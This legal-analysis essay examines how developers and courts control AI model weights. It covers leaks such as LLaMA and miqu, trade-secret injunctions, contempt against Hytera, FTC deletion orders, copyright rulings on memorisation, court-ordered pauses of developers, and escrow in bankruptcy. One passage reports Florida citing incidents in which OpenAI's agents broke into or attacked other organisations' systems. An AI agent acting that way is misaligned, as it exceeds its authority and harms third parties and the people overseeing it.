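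Meta's LLaMA was a much clearer leak. Meta announced the language model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved applicants for non-commercial research only. By 3 March someone had posted a torrent of them on the message board 4chan. All four sizes came to about 219 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit connection can download in half an hour. One user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Meta told the technology news site The Verge that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but it defended how it had released the model.

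Later that month Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. In response to one, GitHub removed llama-dl, a project by the programmer Shawn Presser whose script downloaded the leaked weights. The notices relied on copyright, even though copyright in weights is doubtful, because websites have a strong incentive to comply with copyright notices. US copyright law protects them from liability if they promptly remove material after a proper notice. Trade-secret law has no such procedure. In a 2018 case against the job-review site Glassdoor, a federal judge held that websites can use their general immunity for what users post as a defense to claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

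Meta's takedown notices made the LLaMA weights slightly harder to find but did not stop people from using them. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the model on laptops. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta criticising its weak safeguards, a criticism that a defendant in a trade-secret case could have used. Meta is not known to have sued whoever started the torrent. In July, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

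The "miqu" leak began with a customer's lawful copy. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. He wrote that the file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

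Of the three, Mistral probably had the best claim. It knew which customer the copy came from, the customer presumably owed it a duty of confidentiality, and it could have sued under French law, which implements the directive. But Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which could have made it harder to persuade a judge that the company had taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. He suggested on the file's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit, but didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the file. Other users had already begun to convert the compressed weights back into a format suited to further training, and Mistral had newer models to sell.

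None of these companies is known to have asked a court for help, so the episodes don't show how a judge would have ruled. Each company may have decided that a lawsuit was not worth the cost once the weights were public.

### How quickly courts have acted

The best-known AI trade-secret suits of 2025 and 2026 concern employees, code, data and hardware plans, not leaked weights, but they give some idea of how quickly judges act. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets to a new job at OpenAI. The next month Judge Lin temporarily barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). The order was relatively simple because it restrained one named person. xAI's suit against OpenAI, which sought to hold the whole company responsible, failed.

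A single known holder can also settle, as a former Apple employee named Liu did in a California case that ended in March 2026. He returned the company's confidential information and paid damages, according to the *[Proposed] Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026). The agreement does not explain how Apple could know that he had kept no copy.

A larger dispute began on 10 July 2026, when Apple (2026) sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu (not the Mr Liu discussed above). The alleged secrets concern product design, manufacturing and Apple's suppliers. Apple then sent OpenAI five demands, which OpenAI could accept to avoid a motion for a preliminary injunction. Apple wanted OpenAI to stop using its information, preserve evidence and allow forensic inspections of devices, cloud storage and messages, among other things, according to 9to5Mac's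 *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*. The two sides did not reach a full agreement, and Apple filed the motion in early August, according to Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* called the request "completely unnecessary", saying the company neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets.

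In the first significant order, issued on 13 October, Judge Edward Davila told OpenAI to produce a limited set of records on a faster schedule and allowed Apple to question three individuals and a company representative under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called some of Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken".

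At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). Davila can enforce the agreement, which also requires OpenAI to make forensic copies of devices belonging to 14 employees (MacDailyNews, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets*, 2026). Apple has since said that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop" using its information (MacDailyNews, *OpenAI countersues Apple, alleging trade secret theft and supplier pressure*, 2026). Apple's statement would be accurate if the judge turned the agreement into an order, but accounts of the hearing describe a concession by OpenAI, not a contested injunction.

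Apple therefore got most of its interim protection 96 days after it sued and about ten weeks after it asked for an injunction. The trial is set for 19 July 2027, more than a year after the complaint. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that two similar disputes, Waymo's with Uber and Apple's with the chip company Rivos, ended in settlements, so this case may never reach a verdict. Ten weeks is fast for a complicated lawsuit, but copying a terabyte of weights takes minutes. A developer with clear evidence of an imminent leak would ask for a restraining order, which can come much sooner, but the developer would still need to learn of the threat before the upload finished.

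Apple got less help with finding copies. Davila called its proposal to inspect every device and repository that might contain its secrets a "huge ask", and Apple's lawyer replied that the company would limit inspections to a few employees, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). A developer that wanted to account for every copy of its weights at another large company would probably need a search closer to the one Apple first proposed.

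OpenAI now has a similar problem. In its November counterclaims, it alleges that a former employee sent confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple says it investigated and found no OpenAI secrets, but OpenAI can't check that without the court's help.

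## Whom a court order binds, and how it is enforced against a model

Suppose D, the developer, convinces an American judge that L, the licensee, is using the model in ways its licence forbids. L's copy runs on machines owned by H, the host. To stop this use, D still needs an injunction, and the people who operate the machines must learn of it and have a reason to obey.

### From a winning argument to an order

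American courts don't grant injunctions automatically to plaintiffs who win. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute over eBay's fixed-price sales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction must show that:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- damages and similar remedies would not make up for the injury;
- an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side;
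- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The first two factors favour D if L is about to leak the weights, but not if L has merely run the model more than it paid for. The last two factors depend partly on L's customers. If they are ambulance dispatchers, a judge may be reluctant to order the model switched off overnight and may give L a few months to find a replacement.

Under Rule 65 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2010), a judge can issue a preliminary injunction only after the other side has had notice. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, but the order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time. Private applicants must put up security to compensate the other side if the order turns out to have been wrong.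 For a model that earns millions of dollars a day, the security could be very large.

The order must state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, without referring to another document for that description. A judge therefore can't just tell L to comply with its licence. The order should list the model version, the machines and the accounts, and state whether L must stop running the model, cut off its customers, hand over the files or delete them. If the order only tells L to stop running the model, L can obey and still keep the files ready for redeployment.

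Describing the model in a court order is hard. An order that identified it by its digital fingerprint would not cover a slightly retrained copy, but an order against every "similar" model may be too vague. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) discusses a 1984 case about printer ink, in which a federal appeals court threw out an injunction for roughly this reason. The plaintiff's secrets were precise proportions of publicly known ingredients, so similarity between inks proved little, and the plaintiff had to show that the new inks were substantially derived from its secrets.

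An order against models derived from D's weights would cover a copy that L had fine-tuned or compressed, but not a rival's separately trained model that gives similar answers. A model trained on the answers of D's model would be a harder case. Judges have some latitude. *7th Circuit allows nationwide injunction under Illinois consumer protection law* (2025), which concerns two sellers of rolling papers, quotes the principle that an injunction can be "broad enough to be effective".

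### Who has to obey

Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds only people "who receive actual notice of it by personal service or otherwise", and only if they belong to one of these groups:

- "the parties";
- the parties' "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys";
- "other persons who are in active concert or participation with" anyone in the groups above.

The words "or otherwise" mean that D doesn't have to formally serve the order on H. An email from D's lawyer with the order attached should be enough. But notice doesn't bind H unless H also belongs to one of the groups. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alemite v. Staff* (1930) that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". H is not a party and normally isn't L's agent, so D has to show active concert or participation.

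*Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, shows when a passive host falls outside the rule. The Blockowicz family sued two people over defamatory posts on several websites. The defendants never responded, and a judge ordered them to remove the posts. They ignored the order, so the family sent it to the websites. Every site complied except Ripoff Report, where people complain about businesses. Its terms of service forbade defamation but also gave the site a permanent, exclusive licence to users' posts. The family argued that the site was helping the defendants defy the order by leaving the posts up.

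The appeals court disagreed. It accepted that the site could technically remove the posts, but found that it had "simply done nothing" since the injunction, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2011). Inactivity alone did not count as aiding the violation. A Florida court took the opposite view of the same website in *Giordano*, so the point was not entirely settled.

A court order can more easily bind a provider that keeps supplying a service. After a court order shut down the music service Grooveshark, copycat sites appeared under its name, and the record companies got an injunction against their operators. CloudFlare, which helped deliver one of the sites to visitors, argued that the injunction did not cover it. According to LexPlug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach*, the court held in 2015 that a provider is in active concert with a violator if it knows of the injunction and its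 services directly assist the violation, even if those services are automated and it has no wish to help. EFF (2016), a digital-rights group, argued in a brief for a different case that the rule does not cover neutral service providers, such as companies that register domain names.

### When L loses and H keeps serving the model

D wins a court order requiring L to stop running the model. L ignores it, and H's machines keep running the model for L's customers. D's lawyers send H a copy of the order.

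A court would probably find that H is participating in L's violation. H will cite *Blockowicz* and say that it has done nothing, but Ripoff Report only had to leave existing text online. A model's chips must compute each new answer, and H presumably charges L for this, which makes H's role much closer to CloudFlare's.

D is worse off if L gave H a copy and H now sells access under its own name. L could obey the order completely and H's service would still continue. Because H isn't helping L violate the order, D has to bring a separate claim against H, which raises uncertain questions about copyright, contracts and trade secrets.

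| What H does after it learns of the order | Whether the order against L is likely to bind H |
|---|---|
| Keeps answering L's customers | Probably, if the court follows *Arista* |
| Moves L's copy to other machines so that L can keep running it | Almost certainly |
| Stores L's copy without running it | Probably not, unless the order also forbids L to keep the files |
| Runs its own copy for its own customers | No, unless it is acting for L |

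D can avoid much of this by suing H and L together, or by signing a contract with H in which H promises to suspend any customer whom a court has ordered to stop. The judge can also order L to close its account with H and to tell H in writing to shut the model down. Many hosts will comply voluntarily, as every website but one did in *Blockowicz*.

Outsiders who do take part in violating an order can face the same penalties as the defendant. In August 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that Mexico Sports Distribution, a Delaware company that Fox had not sued, had violated a restraining order by joining a request for an injunction in Mexico. *Fox Corporation v. Media Deportes Mexico* records the penalty as $200,000 a day from 6 September. Rakoff rejected the company's objection that the court had no jurisdiction over it, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Civil Contempt Orders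 Against Non-Parties in Parallel Proceedings*.

### Contempt

If L or H disobeys, D asks the judge to hold it in contempt of court. D must show a significant violation of a clear command, and L or H can defend itself by showing reasonable and diligent efforts to comply. Civil contempt is meant to make people obey or to compensate the victim. The judge can impose a fine that grows every day, forbid some profitable activity or even jail someone, but must lift a coercive penalty once the person complies. If the aim is to punish past disobedience, the contempt is criminal and the accused gets more procedural protection.

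These penalties are less reliable when the company and its copy are abroad.

### Motorola v. Hytera

Motorola Solutions spent years trying to enforce American orders against Hytera, a radio maker in Shenzhen, China. Hytera had hired three engineers from Motorola in Malaysia, two of whom downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents, including source code for Motorola's digital radios, which Hytera used to build competing products. Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017, and in February 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the judge later reduced to $543.7 million. More than 1,600 of the stolen documents were still in Hytera's databases at the time of the trial, over ten years after the theft.

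Judge Charles Norgle denied Motorola's request for a permanent injunction in December 2020, partly because a worldwide ban could cause difficulties during the pandemic. He decided that Hytera should pay a royalty instead, and later set it at $80.32 per radio and $378.16 per repeater, a device that relays radio signals. Hytera then missed a July 2022 deadline to deposit about $49 million in royalties.

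Judge Martha Pacold took over when Norgle retired. She held Hytera in contempt in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. She thought fines would not work and planned to ban Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world until it paid. Hytera made the deposit by early September, before the ban took effect.

Hytera had meanwhile launched a redesigned product line, the H-Series. In June 2022, without telling Motorola or Norgle, it had asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that these radios used none of Motorola's secrets. Motorola learned of the case in November 2023, when the Chinese court served it with the papers. In March 2024, Pacold ordered Hytera to stop pursuing the Chinese case while she considered whether it owed royalties on the H-Series (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Memorandum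 Opinion and Order*, 2024). Four days later she told Hytera to withdraw the case.

On 2 April 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that Hytera had disobeyed a court order. Its *Order for Contempt Sanctions* (2024) banned Hytera from selling or distributing two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day until it complied. The ban also covered subsidiaries, distributors and resellers who received notice. Hytera had three days to send the order to all of them and to its customers, and to announce the ban on its website. It had five days to file proof, including the letters, a list of recipients and screenshots.

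Hytera asked the Shenzhen court for permission to withdraw. The court refused at a hearing but granted permission the same afternoon. Pacold left the sanctions in place. She worried that a later written order from Shenzhen might have other consequences, and Hytera had not produced a promised log of its private communications with the Chinese court.

The federal appeals court suspended the sanctions on 16 April. National Law Review's *Back in the USA* (2024) explains that the judges understood Pacold's suspicion, given Hytera's history of theft and destroyed evidence, but thought that Hytera had done what it could and that penalties for failing to do more would be punitive. The stay lifted the sales ban and the notice requirement and stopped the fine from growing, according to Urgent Communications' *Hytera back in business, as appeals court halts sanctions*. Two weeks of fines at $1 million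 a day come to roughly $14 million, and in 2025 the parties were still arguing about what Hytera owed.

In July 2024 the appeals court upheld $407.4 million of the damages and ordered the lower court to reduce the rest. It also held that the lower court should have reconsidered a permanent injunction, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*. By February 2026 the lower court had heard arguments on the injunction but had not ruled, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Motorola's annual report.

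Pacold held Hytera in contempt twice more in August 2025. The first ruling was for selling a subsidiary for €75.5 million despite an order not to transfer assets (Foretek, 2025, *Motorola Wins Contempt Order Over Hytera Subsidiary Sale*). The second, a week later, concerned Hytera's H-Series radios. Norgle's royalty order listed about 41 products by model number, none of them H-Series radios. But Hytera's engineers had started from code they knew was influenced by Motorola's secrets, then removed the parts they considered to be Motorola's. Pacold found the new radios "substantially like" the old ones and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest.

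This ruling would help D against a licensee that retrains the weights slightly and renames the model. Norgle had already said that Hytera couldn't escape the royalty by renumbering identical radios, and Pacold extended the order to radios with real differences. Her ruling may be overturned, though, as appeals judges seemed unsure in July 2026 that Pacold was right, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*.

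Motorola Solutions (2026) told investors that by 4 July 2026 it had received $232 million towards the damages, a good part of what Hytera owes. Hytera had also pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal the secrets. Its sentence in March 2026 included five years of probation, on condition that it pay Motorola $100 million a year until it settles the civil award.

The threat of losing sales seems to have mattered most in getting Hytera to comply. Urgent Communications' *Hytera global sales of two-way-radio products still blocked* reports Pacold's remark that Hytera often ignored orders unless she threatened or imposed a sales ban. Hytera sells physical products through distributors in many countries, and some of those distributors have American business to protect. A foreign company that used D's model only inside its own offices would have much less to lose. Motorola mostly got money, and the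 royalty order even gave Hytera a licence to keep using the stolen secrets in the listed radios.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has required several companies to destroy models. The best-known case was against Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition, used their photos to develop the technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

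Everalbum settled in January 2021 without paying a fine, and the FTC made the order final that May. The company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed, even partly, with biometric information from the app's users. It had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

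Later orders used similar terms. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, agreed in 2023 to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had to delete facial-recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The duty to tell third parties matters most for custody, because an order that covers only the developer's own disks does not cover copies held by its hosts and customers.

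All of these companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have forced deletion on a company that contested it. A frontier developer has much more reason to contest deletion, because under wording like "even partly" it could have to delete a model over a tiny share of the training data, along with every later model fine-tuned from it.

### Whether the weights contain copies of songs and pictures

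Copyright owners can also try to have a model withdrawn. If a court accepts that the weights contain a copy of a song, the songwriter doesn't need any right in the weights themselves. Courts in Munich and London reached different results on this point in November 2025.

GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, brought the German case, *GEMA v OpenAI*. It showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich I Regional Court held that the lyrics were present in the weights and that this was copying under German law, even though the text existed only as numbers spread across the model. The court also held that the European exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them, does not cover a model that memorises them. It granted an injunction and held OpenAI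 liable for damages. The ruling was open to appeal.

The same court examined storage more closely in *GEMA v Suno*, decided on 31 July 2026. GEMA's testers gave Suno's music generator the lyrics, title and style of six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but none of the music. They generated between 4 and 176 outputs per work and submitted one for each, in which the original melody and harmony were recognisable. According to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*, the court inferred that versions 3.5 and 4 of the model had retained the music, and held that the model files on servers in Germany were infringing copies. The court added that not all models memorise their training data. The ruling was not final, but GEMA could enforce parts of it provisionally if it put up security.

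A weakness of the sampling method is that Suno can argue the result was luck if a tester needs 176 attempts to get one recognisable tune. The counterargument is that a melody and harmony as specific as those of "Daddy Cool" are very unlikely to appear by chance, even in 176 attempts, when the prompt contained no music.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty sued Stability in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an infringing copy, but found that this one was not, because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs.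 She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that particular models reproduced particular works. In London, both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the training images. An English court could still rule against a model shown to have memorised a work, if it treated memorisation as storage.

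But the practical difference for the files is large. Under the Munich approach, storing the weights in Germany can itself infringe copyright, even if a filter stops the model from reproducing the song. German law also lets a copyright owner demand the destruction of unlawful copies, unless that would be disproportionate. A developer can't reliably remove one melody from a trained model, so it may have to buy a licence, retrain, or withdraw that version from Germany. H might also face a claim, since the copies are on its servers. The London ruling gives a copyright owner no such basis for an order against the weights.

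Both rulings are territorial. D could move the files from a German data centre to another country, but the *Suno* court also held that offering the service to people in Germany was an infringement. D could therefore comply by leaving the German market while still running the same weights elsewhere.

### How a judge can check that the files are gone

One objection to a deletion order is that L cannot prove it has obeyed, since it may have kept another copy. Companies can struggle to account even for physical equipment. A broadband provider in Utah admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed foreign network gear, and paid $11,000 to settle the matter, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

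An executive who signs a sworn certificate, such as Everalbum's, risks prosecution if it is false, and so will probably want to know about every backup before signing. But the executive may sign honestly and still be wrong because an engineer forgot or hid a copy.

Auditors can look for those copies by comparing storage records, backup schedules and network logs with the company's list. A large file that left the building should appear in those records. Auditors are good at finding copies left off the list through carelessness, but they are much less likely to find one on a portable drive in someone's desk.

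A judge can also appoint a monitor, an outsider who reports to the court for months or years. A monitor may do better by watching how the company uses its computers than by searching for files, because serving a frontier model to many customers takes a lot of accelerators, and the company would have to explain what they are being used for. A product's behaviour can also reveal a copy. In the Motorola case, small coding errors appeared in the same places in both companies' software. Users recognised Mistral's leaked model by its answers.

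None of this proves deletion, but D may not need proof if it mainly wants to stop a large company from making money with the model. The company would have to hide its continued use from employees, auditors and customers, possibly for years, and the penalty for getting caught could exceed the value of an ageing model. These deterrents are much weaker if the danger is one hidden copy that somebody could use once, for instance to design a weapon.

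The Hytera appeal also limits how far a judge can go to force compliance. Suppose L has handed over everything it admits to having, but D is sure L has another copy. D will want the daily fine to continue until L produces it. If L has no other copy, it can't comply and the fine only punishes it, so D will need some evidence that the copy exists.

### Asking a court to stop a developer

Governments have begun to consider court orders against developers themselves. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion was part of a lawsuit Florida filed in June. Uthmeier also asked the court to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from using human-like language and prolonging conversations.

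As evidence of danger, Florida cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into or attacked other organisations' systems. It also relied on statements by OpenAI's leaders in favour of slowing down: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." A judge might find this persuasive on hardship and the public interest. But supporting an industry-wide rule is different from agreeing to stop alone while competitors continue.

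The order would also be hard to word. Florida's rule on injunctions, like the federal one, requires the order to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. OpenAI could ask who counts as independent, what the guardrails must do, and whether further training of an existing model creates a new one. An order against new development would also leave existing models running. Lawyers are cautious about lawsuits to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. One difficulty is that courts usually want evidence that irreparable harm is likely, and a developer can argue that the feared disaster is speculative.

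A statute could settle some of these questions in advance. In September Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave a new working group two months to suggest how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic responded in a letter dated 15 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it.

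The addition of internal use is important because a developer can run a model for its own research without offering it to the public. Anthropic agreed that leading developers should be able to shut their models down quickly, but warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort. It also supported smaller steps, such as switching off one AI agent or cutting off one customer. In recommendations sent to Newsom on 20 October, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

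An order against the developer would be easier to enforce than one against a thief, because the developer is a known company with a great deal to lose. Under the usual rules, the order would also bind hosts that knew of the order and kept running the model for the developer. A judge would still need time to hear evidence, whereas the US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 without going to court first. If someone else already had a copy of the weights and was running it independently, the state would have to find and sue that person too.

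## Escrow deposits and the insolvency of a developer

A judge can't make a company with no staff or money keep a model running. A licensee, L, can prepare for that by having the developer, D, place a copy of the model in escrow, which means a neutral third party holds the copy and will give it to L if D fails. Software customers began using escrow in the 1980s, according to *Software Escrow* (2024) by Ryan and Sweet, who work for a company that sells escrow services.

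### How software escrow works

Vendors often give customers only object code, which a computer can run but people can't easily repair. If the vendor closes, the program keeps working until something breaks, and then nobody can fix it. Escrow gives the customer a way to get the source code. Baldia's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a guide for lawyers, describes a three-party contract in which the vendor deposits the source code, the escrow agent stores it, and the customer may one day receive it.

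The deposit should let a reasonably technical person run, maintain and modify the software without the vendor's help. Baldia lists source code, build scripts, compilation instructions, maintenance documentation and third-party software among its contents. The vendor must then keep the deposit current, for instance by updating it every 60 days during a custom project or with each new release. Customers often negotiate a right to have each deposit checked. The contract should settle who pays for the check and how long the vendor has to supply anything missing.

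The contract also lists the events that entitle the customer to the deposit. Common ones are insolvency, dropping the product, laying off much of the staff who support it, and a serious failure to perform the main contract. Some agreements add a takeover of the vendor. When the customer thinks one of these events has happened, the usual procedure is as follows:

1. The customer notifies the agent in writing and asks for the deposit.
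2. The agent tells the vendor, usually within five business days.
3. The vendor usually has 30 days to object that the event did not happen or that it has fixed the problem.
4. If the vendor stays silent, the agent releases the deposit. If the vendor objects, the agent keeps it until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

Even without an objection, this can take about 37 days. Baldia advises customers to negotiate shorter periods for critical software and to consider asking for immediate access if the vendor files for bankruptcy.

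Release gives the customer a copy and a licence, while the vendor keeps its ownership rights. The licence typically takes effect on release and lets the customer use and modify the material to maintain the software for its own business. If the agreement ends without a release, the agent returns the deposit to the vendor. The agreement can end merely because nobody paid the agent's fees, and a vendor running out of money may well stop paying them, so L would be wise to pay them itself.

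### Escrow for AI

Some escrow companies now sell escrow for AI systems. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* advertises deposits of weights, training data, prompts and deployment settings, with automatic daily updates and three levels of verification. At the lowest level, automated scans check that the required files are present and intact. The middle level also tracks changes to the model and its training data. At the highest level, engineers try to rebuild the system in an isolated environment and run it. Only this last test gives L much assurance, because a deposit can look complete but depend on an undocumented outside service.

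Codekeeper also suggests release conditions well beyond insolvency, such as a large price rise or the withdrawal of the model version a customer relies on. D has good reason to refuse these, because developers regularly retire old models and D would have to hand over weights each time it retired one.

It is hard to judge how often deposits are unusable, because neither Codekeeper nor Ryan and Sweet give a failure rate or say how often customers claim a deposit. A failure rate from an escrow company would call for some caution anyway, since the company profits if failures sound common, and the deposits that customers pay to have tested may not be typical.

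The American law firm Baker Donelson reports in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* that escrow of model weights is becoming more common as more vendors fail. Neither Baker Donelson nor Codekeeper names a frontier developer that has deposited its weights. A frontier developer could have done so confidentially, but a small vendor that has to reassure a hospital has more reason to sign an escrow agreement than a leading developer does.

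### Why Congress protected licensees

Escrow is most useful when the developer is bankrupt, but American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company reject its executory contracts, which are roughly those under which both sides still have significant duties. The other side can claim damages, but it usually recovers only the same fraction of its claim as the company's other unsecured creditors.

This rule badly hurt the chemical company Lubrizol in the 1980s. The House Judiciary Committee's *Bankruptcy and Intellectual Property Amendments* (1988) describes how Richmond Metal Finishers licensed its metal-coating process to Lubrizol. A year later, Richmond filed for bankruptcy and asked to reject the licence because it thought it could get more money for the process from someone else.

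In 1985, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit allowed Richmond, a bankrupt licensor, to reject its contract with Lubrizol, which lost its right to use the licensed process. The contract was executory because Lubrizol still had to pay royalties and keep accounts, and Richmond still had to tell Lubrizol about lawsuits and other licences. The judges acknowledged that their decision could have "a general chilling effect" on dealings with companies in financial trouble, but held that Congress had left them no choice.

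Some courts gave licensees more protection. In *Petur*, a bankruptcy court refused to let a licensor reject a licence when doing so would have put the licensee out of business. But technology companies told Congress that they were becoming reluctant to rely on licensed technology. One example before the committee was a computer manufacturer that licenses a chip technology and then can't make its computers because the licensor goes bankrupt. A company that builds its product on another company's model takes a similar risk.

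Congress answered with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt licensor rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can now either treat the contract as over or keep its rights for the rest of the term. A licensee that keeps its rights must keep paying royalties, without deducting money the licensor owes it. On written request, the licensor must hand over any material the contract promised, and must not interfere if the licensee is entitled to collect it from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

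### What L would keep

Applied to a model, the section would probably work like this:

| What the contract gave L | After D rejects the contract |
|---|---|
| Permission to use the model | Continues for the rest of the term |
| Exclusive rights | L can still enforce them |
| Delivery of the weights by D or an escrow agent | L can still demand it |
| Repairs, support and staff training | End |
| New versions | End |
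| Hosting by D | Presumably ends |

The statute does not mention hosting, but it frees the licensor from nearly all continuing duties, and running a model for a customer is a continuing and expensive duty. A customer that uses the model only through a login could therefore keep its permission to use the model after everyone has stopped running it, and it couldn't demand the weights because D never promised them.

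Westermeier's *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology* (2010) advises licensees to obtain a licence to the source code at the start, even if they can use the code only after a later release, because "[y]ou cannot retain rights you never had." The licensee then already holds the right when the vendor files for bankruptcy.

The wording of the release conditions can also affect whether L gets the weights. In the textbook chapter *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (2022), Contreras explains that the Bankruptcy Code generally invalidates terms that end or change a bankrupt company's contract solely because of its bankruptcy. Westermeier considers a promise to deliver source code on bankruptcy enforceable under the 1988 law, but L is safer if the contract also releases the weights when D stops providing the service.

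L may have to pay more than it expects. In *Prize Frize* (1994), the licensee of a vending machine that made French fries owed a licence fee of $1.25 million, mostly in instalments, and separate royalties on sales. When the licensor went bankrupt, the licensee kept its rights but argued that it didn't have to keep paying the fee because the fee was not a royalty. The appeals court disagreed because the fee was payment for using the technology, whatever the contract called it.

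The licensee also argued that part of its fee was for duties the licensor had dropped, but it raised the argument too late for the court to consider. This could be the most expensive question in the case for L, because much of what L pays D may be for computing. Westermeier recommends that the contract set a separate royalty for this situation, and for ordinary software he suggests 10 to 20 percent of the annual maintenance fee.

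Section 365(n) covers trade secrets and copyrighted works, but only to the extent that other law protects them. Copyright in weights is doubtful, so L would probably have to argue that they are a trade secret. Baker Donelson thinks a licence of secret weights likely qualifies. It also warns that failing companies often cut security spending, which makes it harder to show that they took reasonable precautions. L's rights could therefore depend on how carefully D guarded the weights in the months before its bankruptcy.

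If the weights don't qualify under section 365(n), L could still go on using a copy it already had. In a 2019 case about trademarks, which section 365(n) doesn't cover, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that rejecting a contract has the same effect as breaching it and can't revoke rights already granted, according to SCOTUSblog's *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC*. It would be harder for L to obtain a copy it had never received, because the duty to hand over material comes from section 365(n).

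### What a usable deposit needs

Suppose L negotiated well, D has failed, and the escrow agent sends L a drive with the weights. To restore the service, L also needs:

- the inference code, with the exact versions of the other software it uses;
- the tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model processes, and the configuration files;
- the standing instructions, filters and links to other systems that turned the model into D's product;
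- passwords and decryption keys;
- test questions with the answers the original service gave, so that L can tell whether the rebuilt one behaves the same way;
- documentation that makes sense to engineers who never worked for D.

Ryan and Sweet argue that a deposit for a language model must include the underlying data as well as the code. A licensee can run the model without its training data, but would want the data if it had to retrain the model. The developer may be unable to deposit data it got from companies that forbid it to pass on copies.

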